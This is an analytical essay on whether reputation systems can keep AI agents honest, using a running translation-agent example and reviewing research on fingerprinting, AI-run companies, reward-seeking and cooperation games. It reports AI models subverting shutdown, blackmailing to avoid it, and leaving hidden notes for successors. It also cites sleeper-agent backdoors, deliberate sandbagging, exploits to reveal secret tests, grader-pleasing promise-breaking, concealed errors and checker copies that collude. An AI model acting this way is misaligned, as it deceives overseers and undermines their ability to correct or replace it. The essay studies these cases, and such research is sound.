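A network could attach ratings to a particular set of parts instead of a name, since the parts can change while the name stays the same. The agent's software would compute a short fingerprint from the weights, prompt, tools and memory, and any change to them would produce a different fingerprint. An operator who wanted to keep the prompt secret could publish a zero-knowledge proof, which would show cryptographically that the agent is running the registered version without revealing what it contains. Hu and colleagues propose that any change should trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. An operator who swapped in a careless model could then no longer use the rating earned with the previous one, though the proposal also implies that ratings of an unchanged configuration are worth keeping.

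They acknowledge an unsolved problem, which is how much of the agent the fingerprint should cover. The translation agent adds terms to its glossary after most jobs, so a fingerprint that included its memory would keep changing, and the agent would never have more than a few ratings. If the fingerprint covered only the weights, the operator could delete the instruction to check every translation and keep his 4.8 rating.

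Resets can also discourage upgrades, because an honest operator who buys a better model becomes a newcomer again and loses 60 dollars a month until he rebuilds his rating. An operator with a ruined rating, meanwhile, can erase it by changing a comma in the prompt. A network could avoid these problems by keeping one record for the configuration and another for the operator. Clients would use the first to judge what the agent is likely to do now, and the second would stay with the operator when the configuration changes.

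Even a perfect fingerprint can't guarantee consistent behavior, because a model's behavior can change while its configuration stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. The hidden behavior survived later safety training.

A simpler approach is to let old ratings count for less. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents look up the reputation of a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Every rating loses half its weight in three days, and an agent can't renew its own score. In simulations where some agents answered correctly at first and then always wrongly, Cairn caught 95% of those agents before the run ended.

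A translation agent whose serious errors rose from 2 to 20 per 100 jobs would be much harder to catch. With forty rated jobs a month and Cairn's three-day half-life, all its ratings together would weigh about as much as six new ones. At that higher error rate, the agent would complete six jobs without a serious error about one time in four, so its recent record would often look perfect.

Quick expiry also reduces the penalty for cheating. If lost business recovers as the bad rating fades, the expected loss from skipping a check drops from $13.50 to about $4.70, and skipping becomes profitable again. Chard and colleagues saw a related effect in their simulations. Once the system identified an agent that had turned bad, other agents mostly stopped using it, so no new evidence came in. Its score drifted back toward neutral, other agents tried it again, and the system had to detect it again.

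### When the operator holds the stake

An alternative is to rely on the operator instead of the model. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable and can bear the consequences. Gatta and colleagues note that on centralised platforms, misconduct can lead to exclusion, legal liability or a costly return to the market, as well as a damaged rating.

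Hu and Rong object that whoever pays often had no control over what went wrong. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had invented a bereavement-fare policy. They say the airline couldn't intervene while the model was producing the false answer.

A loss improves conduct if the person who bears it can change how often the failure happens. Requiring him to be able to prevent every failure seems too demanding. An airline that has to pay for its chatbot's made-up answers has reason to test the chatbot, restrict it to approved text or withdraw it. The translation operator can't stop the model at line 340, but he can pay for a second check that catches most serious errors.

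In their other main case, the loss fell on the wrong human. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had switched off its emergency braking during testing to prevent erratic behavior. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal liability. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for failures in parts of a system that they have little control over.

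Hu and Rong would therefore allow high-stakes agents only under a human who can intervene as fast as the agent acts, whose liability matches their actual control, and who can always shut the agent down. The translation operator, who sleeps while his agent works, would fail the first condition. That condition is reasonable for a self-driving car, but it would rule out most of the unattended work people want agents to do.

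Responsibility is harder to assign when agents hire other agents. Suppose the manufacturer hires a publishing agent, which hires the translation agent, which hires a terminology agent that supplies the wrong word. The manufacturer rates only the publishing agent. If each hiring agent traces half of the faults to the supplier that caused them, only a quarter of the terminology agent's errors are attributed to it. Its expected loss from careless work falls from $13.50 to about $3.40, even though every operator in the chain is known and solvent.

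Hu and colleagues think agents are moving toward having no operator to penalise. Their examples are agents created by other agents, agents still running after their owners have abandoned them, and agents that control their own blockchain wallets. An agent with its own wallet that pays for its computing from its fees would stop running if clients deserted it. The agent itself would then bear the loss, but a victim of its misconduct would have no person to pursue.

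### Companies run by AI and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to have something to lose while still having a human owner. They distinguish two ways of identifying an AI. Thin identity ties each of the AI's actions to a human, so that the law can hold the right person responsible. Thick identity sorts models, instances and sub-agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

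They argue that thin identity isn't enough, even when the human is solvent and easy to find. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, punishing only Wal-Mart would be absurd, because the company usually can't see the employee's intentions, while the employee can choose not to kill. Similarly, an operator can't review every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating to it.

Their proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued like an ordinary company, but AIs run it. Its human owners must register publicly. The managing AI uses a secret digital key to issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to 100 dollars. Anyone dealing with the company can verify these permissions against a public registry. The law would treat any action taken with a valid permission as the company's own, so the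 company couldn't blame a sub-agent for exceeding its instructions.

An A-corp running the translation business would hold its rating, its contracts and, say, 5,000 dollars. It would keep them when the managing AI changed models or replaced every instance, so nobody would have to decide whether the new instances were the same agent.

Arbel and colleagues expect such companies to develop coherent goals without anyone designing them, because an AI needs resources, including computing power, to pursue any goal. A managing AI that gave its key to an AI with different goals might find the 5,000 dollars spent on something else, or lose it in a lawsuit. It would therefore share control only with AIs whose goals it trusted, and give the rest narrow permissions. Managers who judged badly would run out of money, and their companies would disappear. The surviving companies would be those whose decision-makers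 shared roughly the same goals and avoided fines because fines would leave less money for pursuing those goals.

The owner would have limited liability, so he would normally lose no more than he had invested, which may weaken his own incentive. If he put 500 dollars into an A-corp that later held 3,000 dollars of clients' money, he could gain by letting it misuse the money and collapse. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already pursue owners personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud.

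### What would have to be true

The prediction depends first on the managing AI having goals that outlast the current job. If the translation company's manager has the sole goal of finishing today's manual, it has no reason to protect the company's money or rating. Both sides draw on the shutdown experiments. Hu and Rong cite a later series of more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which the most resistant model subverted shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. They take this as evidence that an AI may value the company only while the company serves the AI's own goals. The models resisted in order to complete an assigned task, so the trials suggest the persistent pursuit of a goal that the A-corp requires, but they don't show that the models had goals beyond the task.

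The managing AI would also have to identify which other AIs share its goals. Two copies of one model can have different goals if a user has told one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Arbel and colleagues admit that AIs may misjudge each other or not know their own goals, and they rely on competition to remove the companies that get it wrong.

Hu and Rong answer that selection "culls but does not teach", since a company's models learn nothing from its bankruptcy. Competition could still leave well-run companies in the market, just as clients in the translation network can end up with careful agents without any agent having changed. But this selection would favor honest companies only if dishonest ones reliably lost money. It would also come too late for the victims of a company whose first serious offence was very large.

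Penalties on an A-corp would have little effect if its AIs could get money and computing power elsewhere. A managing AI facing a large fine might copy itself to another machine and start again. Arbel and colleagues think the copy would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. They don't expect the market alone to shut such copies out, since some sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The law would eventually have to require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials, but the necessary registry doesn't exist yet.

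Finally, the AI must benefit from the company's success, even though someone else owns it. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner who disagreed with the AI's goals could take all the profits and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead let the AI spend some of the money as it chose, as a kind of salary. The owner of the translation company could offer its managing AI 200 dollars a month, but that would be an incentive only if the model had something it would spend the money on.

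## Why an agent would care about its standing

A rating can motivate an AI model only if a good reputation helps it achieve its goals. The argument's fifth premise is that whatever chooses the agent's actions gives weight to the loss of standing. This weight is part of what w measures in the no-cheating condition. An operator who wants income clearly cares about losing standing. For the model that decides whether to look up a doubtful term, this premise is the least certain of the five, because it depends on the model's goals.

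In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that AI agents optimise something but that nobody can be sure what. They compare the rewards a developer specifies to a contract between a principal (the developer) and an agent (the AI). No such contract can cover every case, so the AI may pursue something its developer didn't intend. In the research they review, one group found that language models choose as if they had consistent preferences, while another disputed that those preferences are stable or that people can steer them.

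### Four reasons to protect a name

For at least four reasons, the prospect of losing standing could lead the translation agent to run its second check. The agent may have aims that outlast the job, and standing may help it achieve them. Its operator may have instructed it to maximise long-run earnings. Its training may have rewarded conduct that protects a reputation. Or it may imitate the people in its training text, many of whom care about their reputations.

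Pure selection, in which clients simply move their business to careful agents, needs none of these.

All these explanations predict careful work on an ordinary rated job, so we can't distinguish them by observing such jobs. Their predictions differ when the agent knows a job is its last, when nobody will see how it did the work, when it expects fewer future jobs, and when someone offers it an identity with no history.

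If an agent with lasting aims values its standing only as a means, it should not check its work on a job it knows is its last, because standing is of no further use to it. In the running example, checking costs $10 and a ruined reputation costs $13.50 in later income, so the agent should check only if the chance of detection is at least 74%. If detection is certain, it should check as long as it expects at least about seven more jobs. It should refuse a new identity with no record while its own record is good, and accept one if its record has become worse than none. An agent whose aim is for every client to get a good translation will check its last translation too.

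An instruction to maximise long-run earnings should produce the same pattern, but only while it stays in the prompt. If the operator replaces it with "finish as many jobs as possible today", the pattern should disappear, even though the agent's weights and record haven't changed.

Training may have taught the model to check its work, a habit that should persist on jobs like those it trained on. Or it may have taught the model to please whoever scores the work. The model would then be careful on a job that someone will score, even if it is the last one, and careless on an unscored job, even if many more will follow.

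A model that imitates people should do what its character would do. For example, it should finish its last job properly if it is playing a proud craftsman, but not if it is playing a swindler. Rewording the prompt should therefore change the model's behavior even if the payoffs stay the same, and should matter more than changing the payoffs.

| What produces careful work | Known last job | Nobody will see | Shorter horizon | Blank identity on offer |
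|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting aims that standing serves | Stops checking | Stops checking | Stops below about seven expected jobs | Keeps a good name, drops a ruined one |
| Instruction to maximise long-run earnings | Stops checking | Stops checking | Same threshold, while the instruction lasts | Same choice, while the instruction lasts |
| Trained habit | Keeps checking | Keeps checking | No change | No particular interest |
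| Training to please the scorer | Checks if someone scores the job | Stops checking | No change while someone scores each job | No particular interest |
| Imitation of people | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Responds to wording more than numbers | Depends on the character |
| Pure selection | No change | No change | No change | No change |

These four situations would not distinguish an agent that is honest for its own sake from one acting from trained habit, because both would behave the same way. Real agents may also have several of these motives at once.

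### Aims that outlast the job

Arbel and colleagues give the best argument that models have lasting aims. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and reward correct answers. Models learn to keep trying new approaches until one works. Arbel and colleagues believe that this training makes models inclined to pursue goals, as well as better at it. A good reputation would help an agent with almost any goal that takes many jobs to achieve, even if the agent didn't value reputation for its own sake.

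Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, expected someone to wipe its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for its later instances. The notes could be useful only after that instance had ended, which suggests that a model can act for the sake of its successors. But a single incident in a test doesn't show that the model consistently aims to do so.

Agents, as usually designed, have little reason to look so far ahead. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (September 2026), deployed agents still work within one episode and then stop, and the user decides whether to start them again.

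Better memory doesn't necessarily change this. *Agents in the Large* (2026) points out that an agent can keep long-term memories and reuse what it has learned while still organising everything around its current task. The translation agent's glossary may contain terms from two hundred earlier manuals, but the agent uses it only to finish today's manual. Unless training has given the model a longer-term aim, the agent has no reason to care who hires it next month.

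### What the operator asks for

An operator can supply the missing aim in the prompt, for example: "Maximise this agent's earnings over the next year. After a serious complaint, it gets about thirty fewer jobs a month." A model that follows this instruction and understands the figure has a reason to check its work, whatever aims it would otherwise have.

An agent that cares about its standing only because it was instructed to may stop caring if it loses track of the instruction, which can happen during a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had models manage a simulated investment portfolio in which they could aim for low emissions or high profits. Some runs switched the agent to an intermediate goal for a while. The longer the models spent on that goal, the more often they ended up naming a goal other than the one in their system prompt. The longest runs exceeded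 140,000 tokens.

A translation agent could drift in the same way if its operator told it to earn a good rating first and then focus on accuracy. After a hundred jobs spent pursuing ratings, it might keep pursuing them.

An instruction to maximise earnings also gives the agent a reason to cheat whenever cheating pays. If the operator wants every translation checked, he can say so, and the agent then doesn't have to work out whether a check is worth 10 dollars. Hadfield and Koh see the appeal of a broader motive, since people in firms rely on informal agreements that they keep for the sake of the relationship and can adapt to cases their contracts don't cover. Such agreements usually work because the parties can pay each other. Developers mostly train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and Hadfield and Koh leave open whether some form of record-keeping or money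 could make informal agreements work for agents too.

### What training rewards

Most developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that led to a high score. Suppose the translation model trains on ten thousand separate manuals and an automatic grader scores each translation. If the model skips the check on manual 500 and the grader misses the error, skipping becomes a little more likely. The score for manual 500 doesn't depend on what happens on manual 501. This training therefore rewards the model for satisfying the grader each time, but doesn't directly teach it to value later jobs.

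*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether scoring a learner only on the present keeps it from acting for the future. A very simple learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Defecting always earned it half a point more immediately but lowered its score on the next step by a full point. Building a reputation has the same structure, since an agent gives up a little now to gain more later.

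The researchers trained the learner only on its immediate reward, and with standard algorithms it almost never learned to cooperate. They then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often returned, although the rewards were the same. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored better and the program copied them.

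Another algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without such copying. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that accompanied it. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is at any single step.

These learners were far simpler than language models, so we can infer little about AI agents from the percentages. But a developer who keeps whichever version of a model earns the best ratings over several months is doing something similar to copying the best fifth, as is an operator who copies his most successful agent. Selection could therefore produce agents that protect their standing even if nobody trained them to.

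A developer could also reward this conduct directly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might produce, defines an episode as a set of actions that share one reward, so one episode can cover several conversations. If forty consecutive translations shared a reward based on total earnings, skipping the check on the third could lower that reward, and the model might learn to protect its rating until the fortieth.

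### Models that work for the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models' behavior depends on what they think the grader rewards. They trained copies of a model on artificial memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

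A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of about 300 runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive to what the grader rewarded as training continued. Neither checkpoint had safety training, so the results may not apply to the released model.

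The study also included a version of gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its choices moved by an average of 86 percentage points toward its estimate of what the grader preferred, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

The late o3 checkpoint fits the table's description of a model that pleases the scorer. Whether it kept its promises depended on a score for the current task, and the experiment included no later jobs that it could lose. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor watching a deployed model as a kind of grader, so a client's rating might have a similar influence, but they didn't test client ratings.

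A model can please its grader as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Both kinds of model behave alike while someone is watching, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post, asks whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, and says the case for this is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something later. An agent that protected its rating to serve a lasting aim would reason in much the same way.

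Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of prompts partly because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. An agent could also suspect a test when an experimenter tells it that clients will see its rating. A careful answer may then reflect what the agent thinks the experimenter wants rather than any concern for later clients.

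Asking a model about its motives doesn't reliably reveal them. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which an interviewer's expectations influenced how models described themselves. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%, so they sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. Self-reports still have some value, since the models in the goal-drift study generally named the goals they were pursuing. But a translation agent that explains its second check by saying "my reputation matters to me" may only be giving the answer that seems to fit.

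### Imitating people who care about their names

Language models first learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people who worry about their reputations. Hu and colleagues cite an account in which a model learns in this way to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is still a character. A prompt that describes a meticulous translator could therefore produce some of the pride that such a translator would take in her reputation, even if the model has no goal beyond the current job.

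The same process can produce worse characters. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, and which then suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin. Hu and colleagues interpret such results as the model inferring that it is the sort of character who cheats. They also cite a study in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from the Assistant character about seven times faster. A model that imitates concern for its reputation might lose that concern during a long argument with a persuasive client.

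Models are also trained on economics textbooks, as Hadfield and Koh note. A model that recognises a standard reputation game may cheat in the final round because that is the textbook answer, but still check its work on the last task of a real job. An experiment that looks less like a textbook game would be better evidence of how an agent behaves at work.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

Philosophers have long asked how far the fear of losing a good name can keep people honest. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that people need allies to survive, and that allies will accept a known promise-breaker only by mistake. The Foole might benefit from such a mistake, but he can't reasonably count on it.

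This argument depends on the loss being very large. If exclusion from the network would cost the translation operator 10,000 dollars, the 10-dollar check is worthwhile as long as the chance of detection exceeds one in a thousand. The argument is much weaker if the operator can return under a new name the next day.

David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is a good general rule but cheats only when he stands to gain a lot and would do little damage to general trust. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy someone who feels no aversion to living this way. Honest people do feel that aversion, and they also value their peace of mind. Hume adds that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and lose their reputations altogether.

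An AI agent might be good at finding the knave's exceptions. After thousands of jobs, it could estimate that clients notice only one serious error in ten. Skipping the check would then raise the chance of a bad rating by 1.8 percentage points, so the agent would lose an expected 24 cents and save 10 dollars. But an operator can log everything the agent does and run it again on the same manual. Hobbes's reply is stronger if someone reads those logs, because the agent is then more likely to be caught.

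Concern for reputation gives an agent a reason to be honest when it might be found out and has enough future work to lose. It gives no reason to correct a line that nobody will read, or to check the last manual before the network closes. An agent averse to cheating would still do both. The late o3 checkpoint behaved more like an agent that is honest only when it benefits, because it usually kept its promise only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

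### What else an agent would do for its reputation

An agent that values its standing also has a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose the translation agent delivers the manual and then discovers that it mistranslated a safety warning. If it tells the client, it gets a bad rating and loses $13.50 in future income. If it stays silent and clients notice one serious error in ten, it can expect to lose only $1.35. An agent with no interest in its rating would lose nothing by telling the client. The network could encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for confessed errors, but it would have to be less than a tenth of the penalty for errors that clients find.

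Models have already hidden things to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The agent also has a reason to study its raters. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A translation agent that wanted good ratings might find out which pages a client's reviewer samples and check only those.

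Resistance to replacement is the most serious of these effects. Redwood Research contrasts an AI that wants a high reward on its current episode with one that wants to be the AI that people deploy. The second is closest to an agent that values its standing. Redwood describes a hypothetical test in which developers offer an AI full control of its own training on an isolated computer and truthfully tell it that this is a test. An AI that cares only about current reward should accept and set its reward to the maximum, if it believes them. One that wants to remain in use should decline, because accepting would show the developers that they ought to replace it.

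A shared reputation could also stop copies of a model from reporting one another's errors. Suppose the operator uses a second copy of the translation model to check the work of the first. A checker that wants only a high score for its own checking should report every error it finds. But if it wants the model to keep the job, it might leave some out, because too many reports could persuade the operator to buy a different model.

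Redwood Research offers these as conceptual arguments and reports no experiments. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests in which Claude tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. The tests suggest that models can resist replacement, but they don't show that having a reputation makes resistance more likely.

### Can the concern stay limited?

A human translator can take pride in her ratings and still willingly hand over her clients when she retires. Perhaps an agent could likewise care about its rating for one kind of work and about little else. Redwood Research allows that an AI content with a modest role, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, might be safe enough for its developers to make a deal with it. But Redwood also warns that once the agent has secured that role, even a slight interest in longer-term influence would more strongly affect what it does next.

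Developers could try to limit an agent's concern for its standing through training. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains a model to choose actions that a human judges to be good, with no extra reward for what those actions bring about later. Redwood Research thinks this may favour models that care only about their current action, which would have less opportunity to plot with their later selves.

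Such a model would also be indifferent to next month's jobs, so the threat of losing them couldn't make it careful. The human overseer could still approve of the second check because it protects the agent's reputation, but then it would be the overseer who cares about that reputation.

Krueger and colleagues ran the closest test of whether learners concerned with the present act only for the present, and found that some also acted for the future. Moving learners between copies of the game, so that each one's cooperation benefited another, brought cooperation close to its original low level in most cases. But cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations, and the method didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. An operator could try something similar by assigning each job to a randomly chosen model, so that no model builds its own reputation.

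No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language-model agent can protect its rating and still admit errors and accept replacement. An experimenter could give some agents a valuable rating and others none, let each discover a mistake after delivery, and count how many in each group tell the client. The experimenter could then tell the same agents that a better model is about to take over their work, and see whether those with a rating are less willing to hand over materials such as a glossary.

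## Experiments in cooperation games

Researchers have mainly used cooperation games to test whether players behave differently when their conduct affects how they are treated later. In these small, artificial tasks, a player can give something up to benefit another. The games have little in common with work such as translating a safety manual, but they let an experimenter set exactly how much the player gives up, how much the other gains and how long the game continues, which nobody can do in a real market.

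The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in most of these experiments, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so a player who wants only points has reason to cooperate only if doing so raises their score in later rounds.

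### Learners that had to discover reputation

Before language models, researchers studied the problem with simpler programs that learned a strategy from scratch by reinforcement learning. Anastassacos, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether such learners would learn to cooperate when they could see the reputations of randomly chosen partners. The learners had to work out from their own rewards whether helping a partner with a given reputation was worthwhile. Reputation alone wasn't enough to make them cooperate, but they did when the researchers added intrinsic rewards on top of the points earned in the game.

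One likely obstacle is that a good reputation has no benefit until other players reward it. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 5. A learner that helps strangers in a population that ignores reputations loses a point each time, so it learns to stop helping. The other players then never meet anyone whose good reputation is worth rewarding.

McKee and colleagues (2021) gave learners in a group task an internal reward for having a good reputation, and the groups learned to take turns at the shared work. In both studies, cooperation depended on something the designers had added to the reward.

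Later work found that reputation can increase cooperation without giving agents a reason to protect their reputations. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation changes how much weight a learner gives to different sources of information. The paper attributes the extra cooperation to this change in how players learn from one another, not to any direct reward for cooperating. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) links reputation to exploration, or how readily a learner tries something other than its usual choice. A rise in cooperation after reputations are introduced therefore does not by itself show an incentive effect.

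Language models learn from their training text that reputations matter. Cooperation games can test whether they act on this when cooperating means giving something up.

### Shortening the future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied how long a player could expect to keep playing with the same partner. They ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among 24 players, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Depending on the tournament, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. In the prompt, they gave the models this probability and told them to maximise their total score.

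The no-cheating condition predicts when defecting earns more points than cooperating. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points immediately. If the partner never cooperates again, the player gets 1 point instead of 3 in each later round. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, about nine more rounds follow on average, so the defector loses about 18 points over those rounds. With a 75% chance, only a third of a round follows on average, and the defector loses less than a point.

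| Chance of ending after each round | Gain from defecting (points) | Expected loss (points) | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2 | 0.67 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the condition predicts. It usually cooperated when defecting would lose it more points than it gained, and almost never cooperated when defecting would gain it more. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the fewest later points to lose, so the prospect of losing them can't explain its choices.

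GPT-4o mini's higher rate may reflect the shorter matches. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, the average match lasts 1.3 rounds, so about three moves in four are opening moves. A model that opens by cooperating and retaliates only after a partner defects will have fewer occasions to retaliate. Gemini must have defected on nearly all its opening moves to cooperate only 2% of the time. Those defections weren't retaliation, because its partner hadn't moved yet.

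An older pair of models showed a similar contrast. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small differences could be due to chance, but a fall from 77% to 2% is too large to dismiss as chance.

Selection in the tournaments also worked against the cooperative model, GPT-4o mini. After each of five phases, the researchers gave more copies to players that scored well. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini went from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase, although their average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. An operator who kept copying the highest-scoring agent under such conditions would end up with one that defects.

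This experiment tested whether models respond to the length of a relationship. It didn't test reputation, since each model saw only its history with its current partner and nobody else learned what it had done. The models often mentioned the length of the relationship in their written explanations, but they didn't always reason sensibly about it. Gemini once cited a 25% chance of the relationship ending as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", although its opponent was using a forgiving strategy and would probably have returned to cooperation, which would have earned Gemini more.

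### Gossip about strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models a reputation to lose by having them play a donation game in which no two agents met twice. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that its partner gained 5. Any help the donor received next came from a different agent, so the agents could sustain cooperation only through indirect reciprocity.

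The ALIGN system lets the recipient post a public message about what the donor did. The message can take one of five tones, from praise to criticism, and later partners can read it before deciding whether to help. Agents in a comparison group had the same instructions for choosing actions but no messages. The prompts instructed all agents to pursue their own long-term interest and described the game as endless, although the reported scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times per run.

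Zhu and colleagues also varied the weight agents were to give to later points. A weight of 0.5 makes a point in the next round worth half a point now. A donor gives up 1 point and can expect 5 in the next round if its reputation is good, so helping is worthwhile only if the weight is at least 0.2. This condition is met at weights of 0.99 and 0.5, but not at 0.1. The table shows the share of decisions in which agents helped.

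| Model | No gossip, weight 0.99 | Gossip, weight 0.99 | Gossip, weight 0.5 | Gossip, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

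The results for o4-mini come closest to a direct test of whether a stake in future standing changes behavior. The model helped 97% of the time when later points counted half as much as present ones, and 1% of the time when they counted a tenth as much. The weight at which helping breaks even lies between these two values. The gossip system was the same in both cases, so the messages alone can't explain the difference.

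Agents avoiding bad partners can't explain the high rate of helping either, because the game matched them at random. A donor could refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation, but a high rate of helping meant that agents were acting differently from those in the comparison group.

DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode never helped in the game without gossip, but with gossip it helped every time, including in the first round, when no reports existed yet. This makes it less likely that the model helped only to reward recipients with good reports. The prospect of a report on its own conduct better explains why it helped in the first round.

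### Strong reasoners and agreeable chat models

Zhu and colleagues argue that models with stronger reasoning respond more closely to incentives, which can make them either more or less cooperative. Earlier work had suggested that such models cooperate less. The four models they class as reasoning models never helped without gossip. With gossip, these models often helped in the game with no end but mostly refused when the game had a known last round, as the unravelling argument predicts.

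Some chat models helped even when they could only lose points by doing so. GPT-4o mini helped in 36% of its decisions without gossip, and in all of them with gossip at a weight of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues call this over-cooperation. A client may want this in a translation agent, since it would do careful work even with no future jobs at stake. But the threat of a bad rating would do little to improve such an agent, because it isn't responding to that threat.

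Some models don't fit the division between reasoners and chat models. Kimi-K2, in the reasoning group, still helped 52% of the time at the lowest weight. Llama 4 Maverick, in the chat group, helped 94% of the time at the highest weight but less than 25% at both lower ones. The most useful comparison is between the thinking and chat modes of DeepSeek-V3.1. Neither mode helped without gossip, and both usually helped with it at the two higher weights. At the lowest weight, the thinking mode never helped, while the chat mode still helped about a quarter of the time. Extra reasoning seems to have made this model follow the incentives more closely, but even its chat mode responded to them.

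When a donor refused to help, chat models mostly posted neutral messages, while reasoning models mostly posted criticism. A neutral report may do little to discourage the next refusal, so members' concern for their own reputation isn't enough if no one in the network is willing to condemn bad conduct.

In further tests, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, and the others gave it less as reports accumulated. They then added two agents that refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still scored higher than these attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience. The researchers also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad, and even then several models did worse than with full messages. A rating registry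 that accepts almost any number, like ERC-8004's, could confuse agents in the same way.

### Telling a model that its choice will be recorded

A more direct test of concern for reputation changes only what an agent is told about who will see its choice. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this with single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half the trials, the model received a notice that its choice would be recorded and visible to future opponents, and that its reputation score would rise by 1 for cooperating and fall by 1 for defecting. In the other half, the notice said that the choice was anonymous and would not be recorded. The difference in cooperation measures image concern, which is a change in an agent's own conduct when it is told that others will see a record of it.

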